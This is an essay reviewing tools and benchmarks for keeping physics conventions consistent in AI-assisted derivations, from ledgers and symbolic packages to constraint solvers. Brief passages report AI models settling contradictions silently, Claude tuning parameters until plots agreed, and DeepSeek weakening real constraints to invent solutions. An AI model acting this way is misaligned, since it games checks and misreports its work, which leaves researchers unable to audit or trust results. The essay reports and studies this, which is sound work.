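Physical Superintelligence's *Get Physics Done (GPD)* is an open-source package that adds research commands to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. It divides a project into phases, and each phase into plans that different agents can carry out in parallel. Agents working at the same time can't see each other's derivations, so they need a shared record to keep their conventions consistent.

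When a user starts a project, the software asks about the scope of the problem, how to verify the results and which conventions to use. It then locks conventions "for up to 18 physics fields" for the whole project. The README doesn't list the fields, so it is unclear whether they are areas of physics or entries in a record. MTF's *GPD Physics Verification*, the documentation of a separate tool that uses the software, describes default conventions for 18 subfields and gives the metric signature, Fourier convention, natural units and gauge as examples.

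Three of the package's commands check consistency:

- `validate-conventions` checks that conventions agree across all phases.
- `regression-check` looks for conflicting conventions in the summaries and verification reports of completed phases.
- `gpd validate consistency` checks consistency between phases from the command line, along with the general state of the project.

The first two run inside the coding assistant, so a language model presumably does at least part of the comparison. According to its description, `regression-check` reads summaries and reports, not the derivations, so it could miss a formula from the wrong signature if the summary omitted it.

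MTF, which uses agents to propose explanations for physical phenomena and fit them to data, checks conventions automatically. It looks up the default conventions once for each area of physics in the project and includes them in the prompt of every later agent. When an agent writes code to fit data, a tool from Get Physics Done checks the code's conventions before the code runs. If the check fails, the agent gets a description of the violation and one more attempt.

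This arrangement has two weaknesses. If Get Physics Done isn't installed, MTF carries on without the check. Also, a project can cover several areas of physics whose defaults may differ. For example, a project that covers both gravity and particle physics could give its agents two signatures, and the documentation doesn't explain how MTF would choose between them.

Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Get Physics Done as keeping notation consistent between phases. Halverson is affiliated with Physical Superintelligence and helps build the software. The lock is a plausible precaution, but its effect on mixed derivations is unknown. The lectures, the README and MTF's documentation don't compare error rates with and without the lock, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

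### Solver Agent's ledger

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system that records a calculation in a ledger, and uses it to derive results in string theory. Before deriving anything, the language model in charge of the calculation must record its assumptions, including its definitions, notation and conventions. If the problem has more than one reasonable reading, the model must also record which one it is using.

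Each later entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. If a convention turns out to be wrong, a researcher can follow these links to find the steps that need redoing. The system keeps every rejected entry, marks it as rejected, and adds a correction.

Separate language models check the work. A step verifier reads only one entry and the entries it lists as dependencies. A second verifier reads the whole ledger before the system releases an answer and checks, among other things, that the solver hasn't overlooked an assumption or strengthened one without recording it. Both can redo calculations with their own tools.

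Suppose the first entry declares a mostly minus metric and a later one uses the propagator −i/(p² + m² − iε), which belongs to mostly plus. If the later entry lists the first as a dependency, the step verifier receives both and can find the conflict. Otherwise, the verifier receives only a propagator that is correct in some convention, and the error can be found only in the review of the whole ledger. The solver also decides which steps to send to the step verifier, so it may never send this one.

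Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can make a choice without noticing it, and that a verifier can miss an error the solver missed. They report that the system was better than ordinary chat interfaces at finding inconsistencies in their prompts, but give no figures for that comparison.

### Whether models ask about unclear tasks

These systems rely on a model to notice that a choice is missing or two choices conflict. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SCICONVBENCH*, tested this ability in computational science. They created 1,142 cases by taking well-posed problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, and either removing necessary information or adding a contradiction.

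A model could ask one question at a time, for up to 11 turns, before writing a final specification of the problem. Another language model played the user and answered from the original version of the problem. A third judged whether the specification was correct and whether the model had resolved the issue with the user or settled it silently.

The results for partial differential equations show how much this behaviour varies between models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the final specification was correct.

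| Model | Missing information: asked | Missing information: silent | Contradiction: asked | Contradiction: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.1 | 6.6 | 42.5 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 6.6 | 86.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 4.9 | 71.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.4 | 6.6 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 31.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct specification for nearly a third of the contradictory problems without telling the user about any of the contradictions. Somasekharan and colleagues argue that nobody can audit an unreported repair, even when it is right.

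Missing information was harder to handle in fluid mechanics, where the best model asked for it and then got the specification right in only 28.5 per cent of cases. (The abstract gives 52.7 per cent for that field, but the discussion gives that figure as GPT-5.2's overall score.) The models did particularly badly when numerical settings, such as the choice of solver, were missing.

Somasekharan and colleagues also compared two prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One told it to look for gaps and contradictions, while the other told it only to ask whatever it would naturally ask. The more explicit prompt raised the share of contradictions that the model resolved with the user by 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science. For missing information, the explicit prompt helped in fluid mechanics, but the simpler one did as well or better in the other three fields. This suggests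 that it is worth asking a model to check a declaration for contradictions, though this may not help it notice a missing entry.

These numbers are approximate because the judge agreed with human raters on only 71 per cent of a sample when deciding whether a model had resolved a problem with the user. The benchmark also doesn't test metric signatures or factors of 2π, and newer models may do better.

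If a user leaves out the metric signature, a model can usually pick one and declare it, because either choice gives the same physics. It needs to ask only if the result has to fit into work that already uses a particular convention. Conventions differ in this way from most of the missing information in these tests, such as the speed of a fluid, where a wrong guess changes the physics.

### When a model declares one convention and uses another

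Schwartz found that Claude went back to textbook defaults even after writing down its conventions, which is a serious objection to relying on written declarations alone.

A declaration lets a reviewer identify a conflict from a single line. Suppose a derivation with no declaration contains p² = −m². The line could be a mistake, or the writer could be using the mostly-plus metric signature, and the reviewer has to study the rest of the derivation to find out. If the derivation declares p² = m² at the start, the line contradicts the declaration, and the reviewer can point to both and ask for a correction.

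The contradiction doesn't show which equation is wrong. If every other line uses mostly plus, the declaration is the mistake and the final result may be correct. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a framework whose verification step grades problems on a scale rather than only passing or failing results. A result that rests on a weak premise gets a different grade from one that is wrong. A similar scale could distinguish a derivation that contradicts only its declaration from one whose equations contradict each other.

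Some mismatches do not appear in the text. A writer might declare an inverse Fourier transform with a factor of 1/(2π)³, then use the symmetric prefactor without showing it and go directly from 1/k² to a potential of 1.25/r. The reviewer knows from the declaration which factor to use, but still has to do the integral to find that the potential should be 1/(4πr).

### Length and attention

Declarations add little length. The sample table is roughly 500 tokens long. Including it in each of the 102 tasks in Schwartz's plan would have added about 51,000 tokens, or 0.14 per cent of the 36 million that the project used.

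The larger drawback is that a long declaration adds to the text a model has to search for the right convention. Physical Superintelligence aims to keep its main project record under 150 lines and provides a command that moves older entries to an archive. The declaration should stay in the active record because later phases still use its conventions.

A writer can shorten a declaration by leaving out choices that don't affect any formula in the calculation. The sample omits the sign of Einstein's equation, for example, because the calculation doesn't involve gravity. It also helps to repeat an entry where it is used, as Bai and Huang do by stating their metric signature and their definition of κ directly below the action that uses them.

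Asking the user about the eight entries in the sample one at a time would take eight exchanges. A model can instead propose the whole table and let the user correct it, which takes one exchange if the table is acceptable. The user then has to read the table carefully, because a wrong entry they approve will look like a deliberate choice to everyone who checks the derivation later.

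## Conventions built into symbolic tools

A derivation can follow its declared conventions on every written line and still pick up a different one from software. Computer algebra systems have default conventions, so two systems can give different answers to the same request.

### The Fourier transform of a Gaussian

SymPy, an algebra package for Python, gives the Fourier transform of exp(−x²) as √π exp(−π²k²), while Mathematica gives exp(−ω²/4)/√2. Both are correct but use different conventions. SymPy puts the 2π in the exponent and uses no prefactor, which corresponds to setting FourierParameters to (0, −2π) in Mathematica, where the default is (0, 1). Substituting ω = 2πk makes the exponentials the same, but the prefactors still differ by a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5.

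Suppose a model calculates the transform in SymPy, then passes the result to Mathematica's inverse transform and treats k as ω. The result is

(1/√(2π)) ∫ √π e^{−π²ω²} e^{−iωx} dω = 0.40 exp(−x²/(4π²))

instead of exp(−x²). The curve is 2π times too wide and less than half as high as it should be. Neither program reports an error, because each has correctly carried out the operation it was given.

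The Gaussian's symmetry hides a third error. SymPy's forward transform and Mathematica's inverse both have a minus sign in the exponent, so a function that isn't symmetric would also come out reversed. Setting Mathematica's parameters to (0, −2π) removes all three errors.

### Sign settings in FeynCalc and xAct

The Mathematica tools FeynCalc and xAct handle sign choices differently. FeynCalc is a package for the algebra of particle physics amplitudes, and xAct is a suite of packages for the tensor calculus used in general relativity.

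| Choice | FeynCalc | xAct |
|---|---|---|
| Metric signature | mostly minus, with no setting | the user gives the sign of the metric's determinant, and the components if needed |
| Curvature signs | not applicable | `$RiemannSign` and `$RicciSign`, both +1 by default |
| Levi-Civita symbol ε | `$LeviCivitaSign`, −1 by default | `$epsilonSign`, +1 by default |

FeynCalc's `$LeviCivitaSign` sets the sign in front of 4iε^μνρσ in the trace of four gamma matrices and γ5. If γ5 = iγ⁰γ¹γ²γ³, that trace is −4i for the indices 0, 1, 2, 3, so the default sign of −1 requires ε⁰¹²³ = +1. A writer who takes the trace from FeynCalc and then substitutes ε⁰¹²³ = −1 from another text reverses the sign of every term with a single ε.

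xAct takes the sign of the metric's determinant as input, but in four dimensions this sign doesn't distinguish (−,+,+,+) from (+,−,−,−). Both have an odd number of minus signs, so both determinants are negative. In five dimensions the sign does distinguish the two conventions, because the mostly-minus signature has four minus signs and therefore a positive determinant.

A computer algebra system also accepts formulas from the wrong convention. If a user enters the rule p² → −m² in a mostly minus calculation, the system simply replaces the symbol p². Menzo and colleagues contrast this with compiled code, where a type error stops the program. Algebra software has no comparable check, because nothing in the expression indicates which convention the user intended.

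### How Diagrammatica fixes the conventions

Menzo and colleagues' toolkit, Diagrammatica, avoids this problem by not letting the model write the algebra. An exact calculation of a decay has five steps:

1. The model fills in a short specification of the process, with the particles, their spins and the type of interaction. It chooses the interaction from a list of 20.
2. A fixed program turns the specification into a FeynCalc script.
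3. FeynCalc runs the script, which evaluates the traces, sums over spins and calculates the decay rate.
4. The toolkit returns the formula, and the model can ask for limits such as massless particles.
5. Another tool exports the formula as a Python function, so that later steps can use it without the model copying it.

The fixed program sets the signs in the spin sums and the normalization of the spinors, so the model never writes them. The model makes three to five choices instead of the roughly 15 in a script written from scratch. A physicist can check those choices at a glance.

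A number in the specification can still depend on a convention. The paper's example for a Higgs boson decaying into a bottom quark and its antiquark lists a coupling of 0.017. This is close to √2 m_b/v, the usual definition of the quark's coupling, where m_b is the quark's mass and v = 246 GeV is the constant part of the Higgs field. But the correct input to the toolkit's exact formula is the number that multiplies the fields in the interaction, m_b/v, or 0.0113.

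Menzo and colleagues use m_b/v when they test the exact formula, and get a decay rate of 1.91 MeV. Using 0.017 in the same formula would give 4.3 MeV. The example is harmless where it appears because that mode makes only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The Diagrammatica paper acknowledges that such a tool can compute only what its designers foresaw. For instance, some theories have a separate coupling for each ordered pair of fermion types. Two of these couplings can contribute to the same decay, but Diagrammatica can't derive the interference between them. Each exact calculation also covers only one diagram. For an electron and a positron annihilating into muons, someone would have to combine the photon and Z terms outside the tool, and their relative sign would again depend on the writer.

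### Nineteen decay formulas

To test the toolkit, Menzo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for every basic way a particle of spin 0, ½ or 1 can decay into two others through a single interaction. Claude produced 19 formulas in one session of 66 tool calls and 29 minutes of model time. It also used Mathematica to compare formulas written with two different sets of couplings, and all six differences were exactly zero.

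The printed catalogue nevertheless contains an error. For a spin-1 particle of mass M decaying into fermions of masses m₁ and m₂, the rate is proportional to

(g_V² + g_A²)Q + 6m₁m₂M²(g_V² − g_A²),

where Q depends only on the masses, and g_V and g_A are real couplings. The catalogue defines g_V = (g_L + g_R)/2 and g_A = (g_L − g_R)/2, where g_L and g_R are the couplings to left-handed and right-handed particles. Substituting these gives

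½[(g_L² + g_R²)Q + 12m₁m₂M²g_Lg_R].

In the second version, the catalogue has a 6 where there should be a 12, and three other formulas are missing the same factor of 2. If g_L = g_R and the fermions are almost too heavy for the decay to happen, the printed formula gives a rate about 25 per cent too low. The comparison in Mathematica found no difference, so Claude probably lost the factor when typesetting the results. A fixed backend doesn't prevent errors like this one, which isn't a mixed convention but a mistake made in writing the formula out again.

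Claude also compared four calculated rates with measured ones. None of these comparisons could have revealed the missing factor.

| Decay | Calculated rate ÷ measured rate | Why the missing factor has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson to bottom quark and antiquark | 0.98 | the formula has no such term |
| Z boson to electron and positron | 1.00 | the electron's mass is negligible |
| W boson to electron and neutrino | 0.99 | g_R is zero |
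| Top quark to W boson and bottom quark | 1.04 | g_R is zero |

The four comparisons do rule out a wrong overall factor of 2 or 2π in those formulas.

The toolkit's order-of-magnitude estimates also provide a weak check. In a second test, on rare muon decays, two of these estimates differed from a full numerical calculation by factors of about 2 and 4. Such an estimate could expose a missing factor of (2π)³ but is too imprecise to expose a missing factor of 2.

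In the formulas for decaying fermions, Claude specified an antifermion among the products, where a physicist would normally expect a fermion. This reverses the sign of the product's mass in the spin sum. With a scalar coupling, the rate then contains (m₁ − m₂)² − m_S² instead of (m₁ + m₂)² − m_S², where m₁, m₂ and m_S are the masses of the decaying fermion, the lighter fermion and the spin-0 particle. If m₂ is half of m₁ and m_S is negligible, using the catalogue's formula for the ordinary decay gives one-ninth of the correct rate.

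FeynCalc correctly calculated the process it was given. When Claude later tried to apply the same pattern to the top quark, a check in the estimation tool reported that the decay would violate charge conservation, and Claude corrected the error. That check could not have caught the choice for neutral particles.

Menzo and colleagues ran each test once and didn't compare the toolkit with a model writing its own FeynCalc code. Their results show that the design works on these problems, but not how many errors it prevents.

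### Stored theories in SolutionsX

A tool can store a whole theory with its conventions instead of restricting the model to a list of calculations. *SolutionsX* (Dimitrov, 2026) describes a Mathematica package built on xAct that does this. Its examples come from supergravity, a family of theories that combine general relativity with a proposed symmetry between particles of different spin.

A record in the package contains either a theory, with its fields and equations, or an explicit solution, such as a black hole. Loading a record rebuilds all its definitions in a new Mathematica kernel, the process that runs the calculations. A user can then substitute a solution into the stored equations and check that every component simplifies to zero.

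A fresh kernel matters because a long session can contain definitions the user has forgotten. For example, if someone changed `$RicciSign` for an earlier calculation, later results in the same session could depend on the new value. Dimitrov gives agents a tool that reruns a script in a new kernel and returns the full output, including any warnings.

One of the stored theories contains an electromagnetic potential A whose normalization differs between papers. The package represents the normalization with a symbol, C_x. In the stored black hole solution, A is proportional to 1/C_x, so the product C_x A has the same value in every normalization.

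If a user sets C_x = 2 but copies A from a paper that uses C_x = 1, the electromagnetic terms in Einstein's equation are four times too large, and the check no longer gives zero. Reversing the sign of A wouldn't affect Einstein's equation, which contains only products of two fields. It would generally make the check fail for the theory's version of Maxwell's equations, where one term is linear in the field and another is quadratic. But the quadratic term also contains ε, so reversing the sign of ε as well would make the check pass again.

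The paper itself shows the benefit of storing equations as code, since loading its stored equation avoids a sign error in its printed action. The printed action contains R − 12/ℓ², where ℓ is a length related to the cosmological constant. With the paper's mostly plus metric, that action gives R_μν = +4g_μν/ℓ² in empty space. The stored equation gives R_μν = −4g_μν/ℓ², which is correct for this theory's negative cosmological constant and requires R + 12/ℓ² in the action.

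#### Three runs by an agent

Dimitrov gave Claude Code three tasks. In each run it had the package, some supporting tools and the task, but none of the earlier attempts.

| Task | Time | What went wrong | How it was resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a three-dimensional theory of gravity and check its black hole | about 35 minutes | a line break cut an expression in two, and the agent stored zero as an equation of motion | a later calculation failed, and the repair took four minutes |
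| Reproduce an accelerating black hole from a published paper | 40 minutes | the check of Maxwell's equations reached its time limit three times | the agent kept some functions general, and Dimitrov suggested a better coordinate |
| Reproduce the same paper's thermodynamics | about 2 hours | an expression for stress at the boundary was too large to simplify | the agent expanded it as a series before substituting values |

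The stored zero is the most worrying of these errors. Every solution satisfies 0 = 0, so the package would have verified any black hole solution against it. A check in a fresh kernel would have given the same result, because the mistake was in the record, not the session.

In the three runs, Dimitrov counts seven silent failures, meaning wrong or empty answers with no error message. Notes from earlier work helped the agent catch six, and the seventh was the stored zero. None of the failures he describes is a mixed convention.

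An earlier agent without the supporting tools worked on the published paper for about twelve hours without succeeding, while the second and third runs together took under three hours. Dimitrov doesn't present this as a controlled comparison. He discloses that Claude Code wrote almost all of the section describing the runs.

### Types and formal definitions

Some programming languages can reject a mixed signature before a program runs. In a typed language, every value has a declared type, and the compiler won't pass a value to a function that requires a different type. A physics library for Rust, a typed language, has separate types for the two signatures. Its index, docs.rs' *Crate deep_causality_physics*, lists `EastCoastMetric` (also named `RelativityMetric`) for mostly plus and `WestCoastMetric` (also named `ParticleMetric`) for mostly minus.

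A function that requires a `WestCoastMetric` can't accept an `EastCoastMetric` by accident. But the library also defines an interface that both types share, and a function written for that interface accepts either. Such a function is safe only if its formula handles both signatures correctly.

Types for the metric also leave other conventions unprotected. The docs.rs index gives the pressure of a magnetic field as B²/(2μ₀), which is an SI formula, and the energy density of an electromagnetic field as ½(E² + B²), which is correct in Heaviside–Lorentz units with c = 1. Magnetic pressure equals magnetic energy density, but for a field of 1 tesla the first formula gives about 398,000 joules per cubic metre, while putting the number 1 into the second gives 0.5. Separate types for SI and Heaviside–Lorentz fields would let the compiler catch an SI value used in the second formula.

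The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof. Physlib, a physics library for Lean, defines the metric of flat spacetime once, as the diagonal matrix with entries (1, −1, −1, −1), so theorems that use this definition are in the mostly minus signature. To combine them with results for a mostly plus metric, a user has to state how the two metrics relate and prove that the translation is valid.

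Lean doesn't check whether a user's assumptions describe the intended physics. If someone assumes both p² = m² and p² = −m² for a particle with nonzero mass, the assumptions contradict each other, so Lean will accept a proof of any statement from them. Lean protects best against mixed conventions when a derivation takes its formulas from proved theorems instead of adding them as assumptions.

### Claude with Maple and a worked example

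A general-purpose algebra system can handle calculations that no specialized tool supports, but the model then has to get the conventions from its prompt. Anamaria Hell and Leander Thiele tested one way to provide these conventions in a 2026 preprint, *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*. They connected the computer algebra system Maple to Claude and asked Claude to derive equations for small disturbances in modified theories of gravity.

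In *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity* (Yanjiang, 2026), the prompt described the theory and the form of the metric, and included a complete derivation for a well-understood theory. Claude then had to repeat the derivation for a slightly different theory. Yanjiang doesn't mention a separate list of conventions, but a metric written out in full shows its signature, and a worked derivation can show the other conventions where they are used.

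Claude solved most of the problems when it had a sufficiently detailed example. With only a written description of the method, it solved three of nine and needed an average of nine restarts per program. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conventions, because removing the example also removed a demonstration of the method.

Some of the grading was lenient too. Yanjiang reports that in one case Claude left out the equations for the undisturbed universe but still passed, because the missing terms didn't affect that problem. In a more complicated theory, the same omission could have led to a wrong prediction, even if Maple had done the rest of the algebra correctly.

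## Inferring the conventions from the expressions themselves

Algebra software can't determine which convention a formula follows, and many derivations don't declare one, but the formulas still contain evidence of which one was used. A marker expression is one that reveals its writer's convention. For example, p² = −m² indicates a mostly plus metric. The test equations in a declaration are markers that the writer supplies on purpose. A program could collect the markers in a derivation and check whether a single set of conventions fits them all, as joint validity requires.

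### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. List the convention variables, which are the choices a text can make, and the options for each. The metric signature has two options, for example, and the units of charge have three.
2. Scan the derivation for marker expressions, and record the line number and exact characters of each.
3. Turn each marker into a constraint, a condition that the variables have to meet.
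4. Look for an assignment, with one option for each variable, that meets every constraint.
5. If there is none, return the smallest sets of lines that conflict.

The search in step 4 is easy because ten variables with two options each have only 1,024 possible assignments, and a computer can try them all. If exactly one assignment fits, the markers are consistent and the program has found the conventions. If several fit, at least one convention is still undetermined.

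Step 5 comes from constraint solving, where a minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) uses the simplest method to find one. The program removes one constraint at a time and checks whether the rest still conflict. If they do, it leaves that constraint out, and otherwise it puts it back. Ulrich Junker published a faster related method, QuickXplain, in 2004.

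The three lines about de Sitter space form a minimal conflicting set. Let a be +1 for a mostly minus metric and −1 for a mostly plus one, and let b be the Einstein sign. Then p² = m² requires a = +1, the plus sign in front of 8πG requires b = +1, and R = 12H² requires ab = −1. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but multiplying all three gives a²b² = −1, which is impossible.

### What each marker implies

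| Marker expression | What it implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| p² = m² | mostly minus | p is a physical momentum, not a Wick-rotated one |
| i/(p² − m² + iε) | mostly minus | ε is positive |
| (□ + m²)φ = 0 | mostly minus if □ = ∂_μ∂^μ, mostly plus if □ has the opposite sign | φ is a free field with a positive squared mass |
| F^{0i} = −E_i | mostly minus | F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ, and A⁰ is the ordinary potential |
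| ε^{0ijk}F_jk = −2B_i | ε⁰¹²³ = +1 in mostly minus, −1 in mostly plus | F_μν has the same definition |
| R = 12H² in de Sitter space | mostly plus with a positive Einstein sign, or mostly minus with a negative one | R is the scalar curvature |
| d/dt becomes −iω | e^{+iωt} in the forward transform | the line transforms a function of time |
| ∫ d⁴p/(2π)⁴ | 1/2π per dimension on the momentum integral | the 2π is not in the exponent |
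| ∇·**E** = 4πρ | Gaussian units | ρ is the total charge density |
| e² = 4πα | Heaviside–Lorentz units with ħ = c = 1 | e is the size of the electron's charge |
| voltage noise of 4kTR | one-sided spectral density | the density is per hertz |
| ūu = 2m | spinors that need 1/(2E) in the rate formula | u is a spinor of definite momentum |
| −iη_μν/p² | nothing about the signature | the author has dropped iε |

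Some markers fix a convention directly, while others only link two conventions. One of Liu and colleagues' problems defines the electric and magnetic parts of a field through F^{0i} = −E_i and ε^{0ijk}F_jk = −2B_i. With the usual definition of F, the electric equation implies a mostly minus metric, and the magnetic equation then implies ε⁰¹²³ = +1. A program that searched only for p² and □ would miss both equations.

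The choice of Fourier transform function in a script is also evidence about the convention in the accompanying derivation. Many equations in optics are written for waves with phase kz − ωt, which goes with a plus sign in the exponent of the forward transform from time to frequency. The `fft` function in MATLAB, a numerical programming language, has a minus sign in the exponent. *Tutorial of Fourier and Hankel transforms for ultrafast optics* (2024) therefore uses the inverse function, `ifft`, to go from time to frequency. Using `fft` instead reverses the frequencies in the pulse, and the reversed pulse doesn't obey the same equation.

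### A five-line example

Suppose a derivation contains these lines:

1. A free field obeys (□ + m²)φ = 0.
2. On shell, meaning for a real particle, p² = m².
3. The propagator is −i/(p² + m² − iε).
4. The loop contributes an integral over d⁴p/(2π)⁴.
5. The charge satisfies e² = 4πα.

With the usual definition of □, the wave equation and p² = m² both imply a mostly minus metric, while the propagator implies a mostly plus one. The integral and the charge fix conventions unrelated to the signature.

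The program starts with all five lines. It leaves out the wave equation because the other four lines still conflict without it. Removing p² = m² ends the conflict, so the program puts that line back, and it keeps the propagator for the same reason. The conflict remains without the integral and the charge, so the program drops both. This leaves a minimal conflict between p² = m² and the propagator. Removing a different line first can give the other minimal set, the wave equation and the propagator, so a useful report should list both sets.

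The propagator belongs to both sets and conflicts with two markers, which makes it a natural suspect but doesn't prove that it is wrong. Suppose the derivation uses the propagator to find the force between two particles at rest, and substitutes p² = |**q**|², the correct value in the mostly plus signature. The resulting force is then correct. If the wave equation and p² = m² appear only in the introduction, they are the lines to change, even though they are in the majority.

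If the writer instead substitutes p² = −|**q**|², the denominator vanishes at |**q**| = m and the propagator needs changing. The substitution is itself a marker, but the writer may not show it. Markers are also not independent evidence, since ten formulas copied from one textbook all reflect a single choice of metric.

A program could also run the check while the model writes the derivation. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that translates each of a model's answers into a constraint, adds it to the earlier ones and calls a solver. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver returns the answers that conflict. Applied to the five lines, this method would detect the conflict at the propagator, before any later line used it. The writer would still have to decide which signature to keep.

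### Where the inference can go wrong

Bai and Huang's article on the bending of light is a useful test case because it has a full conventions page. Its scalar propagator, the mass terms in its action and its low-energy limit, t → −|**q**|², all fit its stated mostly minus metric. However, one formula in the introduction doesn't fit that metric. It lists the kinds of terms an amplitude can contain, including ln(−q²) and ln(1 + q²/m²), where q is the momentum transfer.

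For a static force, q² = −|**q**|² in the mostly minus signature. The article associates ln(1 + q²/m²) with a potential that falls off as e^{−mr}, but that potential requires ln(1 + |**q**|²/m²), which is ln(1 − q²/m²) in the article's own convention. The printed version would give a potential that oscillates with distance. The error doesn't affect the later results because the formula is only schematic and they don't use it. A program would detect the error only if its list of markers included logarithms of this kind.

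A program with a single variable for the directions of the momenta would also report a false conflict at the article's announced hybrid convention. One remedy is to give every constraint a scope, such as a section or a group of equations, and to create a new copy of the variable after an announced switch, connected to the old one by the translation rule. The program should still check the formulas after the announcement, because the writer may have failed to translate one of them.

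If the program allows for redefined symbols such as Jenkins's reversed □, the wave equation in the five-line example no longer conflicts with the propagator, since both then fit a mostly plus metric. The propagator still conflicts with p² = m², but if the derivation lacked that line, the program would find a consistent assignment and might miss a real error. It should therefore report that the lines agree only if □ has an unusual sign, and look for the author's definition.

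Two switches can also cancel out. Suppose a derivation in de Sitter space uses a mostly minus metric and a positive Einstein sign, but its writer takes both the wave equation (□ + m² + ξR)φ = 0 and R = 12H² from a text with a negative Einstein sign. The product ξR is still right, so the field behaves correctly. The solver reports conflicts anyway, because each borrowed formula disagrees with Einstein's equation as written in the derivation. These reports are useful to someone who plans to reuse the value of R, but a reviewer who cares only about the field's behaviour may consider them false alarms.

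A sign error can look exactly like a switch of convention. Getting the sign of the mass term wrong in the mostly minus wave equation gives (□ − m²)φ = 0, which is the mostly plus equation. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, defines such an error as a single wrongly written sign in the middle of a computation. Of the 270 sign errors in its data, four models in its third tier made 221, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. A solver can't distinguish a miscalculated sign from a formula recalled from a book that uses the other convention. Both need correcting, but only the recalled formula makes the derivation mixed.

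Some derivations contain too few markers for the program to check their conventions. A calculation with massless particles may have only □φ = 0, p² = 0 and photon propagators without iε, and none of these reveals the signature. The program should then report that the signature is undetermined, because reporting only that it found no conflict would be true but misleading.

The scan can also miss or misread markers. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each marker, independently of the others, it finds both lines of a two-line conflict 81 per cent of the time and all three lines about de Sitter space 73 per cent of the time. Misreadings are a bigger problem. If the scan has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each marker, a consistent derivation with 100 markers has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one misreading, and one can be enough to create an apparent conflict.

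### Precedents in program code and mathematics

The most similar working method is software that infers physical units from program code. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a tool for drone firmware, the code that controls the aircraft. Programmers usually store a distance as a plain number, so nothing prevents them from subtracting metres from centimetres. One such error made a drone fail to detect that it would pass too close to an obstacle.

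The tool takes known units from the files that define the drone's messages. It infers others by running the firmware in a simulator and comparing stored numbers with quantities whose units it knows. For example, if a variable stays close to the altitude in metres, it is probably in metres too. The tool then turns the code into constraints and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver. If no assignment of units satisfies them, the tool reports an error.

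Each variable also has a frame of reference, such as the direction a drone is facing. Frames resemble conventions because two angles in different frames have the same units. Taylor and colleagues used the tool to find 14 previously unknown errors in two widely used firmware packages, and at least 12 of them involved frames. The tool also found five of six known errors. But when they examined its output for five randomly chosen files, only 20 of 32 reports were correct, a false alarm rate of about 38 per cent.

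Some false alarms occurred because the tool didn't recognize a function that converted between units. A convention checker might overlook a translation between conventions in the same way. The tool missed the sixth known error because it treated an ordinary multiplication as a conversion. An earlier tool, Phys, relied on variable names, which can also mislead. It assigned metres to variables whose names end in "position", but drone firmware doesn't always use metres for them.

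The tool stores the scale of a unit as a logarithm, so metres are 0 and centimetres are −2. Multiplying two quantities then adds their scales, so the solver only has to handle linear equations. The same method would work for factors of 2π. If the forward Fourier transform has a prefactor of (2π)^u per dimension, the inverse has (2π)^v, and the exponent contains no 2π, then u + v = −1. The mismatched Coulomb calculation has u = 0 and v = −½, which breaks this rule.

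A similar tool for Fortran shows that an inconsistency isn't always a mistake. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) applied the tool to part of a widely used weather model, with people supplying the units of some variables. In one 693-line file, 28 annotations were enough for the tool to report inconsistent units in several instances of an equation. The code contained an undocumented unit conversion, not a direct bug. In another file, at least a third of the 25 annotations were unnecessary because the tool could have inferred those units.

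Other software helps to work out what a symbol means, which a convention checker has to know before it can interpret □ or ε. *MioFFAn* (2026) presents a tool, partly automated by language models, for annotating formulas so that computers can process them. It builds on earlier work, including MathAlign, which links the symbols in a formula to their descriptions in the text, and MioGatto, which people use to annotate the meaning of each symbol.

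In mathematics, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) tests whether a formal version of a statement means the same as the original in words. Its main method examines what follows from each version, so it can't detect what the paper calls convention drift, where the usual consequences stay the same. An additional test predicts what types of mathematical object the formal version should contain and looks for differences. This test raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by only 0.04.

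### An exact solver or a model that reads the whole text

A language model could find the markers and pass them to a solver that checks whether they are consistent, or it could read the derivation and judge its consistency directly. The solver makes no logical mistakes, but it depends entirely on the markers it receives. A model that reads the whole derivation can also use explanations and context, such as a footnote that redefines a symbol.

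Sarkar compared similar approaches on 77 scheduling, colouring and packing problems. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 98.7 per cent right when it reasoned in ordinary text, and 89.6 per cent when it translated the problems for a solver and could revise its translations. All the errors with the solver were in duty scheduling, one of the seven problem types, where the constraints involve counting across the whole timetable.

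A solver's report of a conflict can nevertheless improve a weaker model's behaviour. DeepSeek-v3.2 revised its translations of 14 problems that had no solution. When the feedback was only that the solver had found no solution, the model removed or weakened genuine constraints and invented a solution in 11 cases. When the feedback listed a minimal set of conflicting constraints and included the possibility that the problem was unsolvable, the model invented a solution in one case. It had invented none when working without a solver.

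If the program reports only that the conventions are inconsistent, the model might flip whichever sign makes the warning disappear, as Claude adjusted parameters to make Schwartz's plots agree. The feedback should quote the conflicting lines and allow the model to respond that the program misread a marker.

Models that judge a text directly may be particularly weak at reasoning about signs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models sets of small conditions, each requiring an odd or even number of statements to be true. The contradiction appears only after combining many conditions, and the paper concludes that current models lack a robust way to do this. Sign constraints such as ab = −1 have the same mathematical form. Most convention conflicts probably involve only two or three lines, though, so they should be much easier to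 detect.

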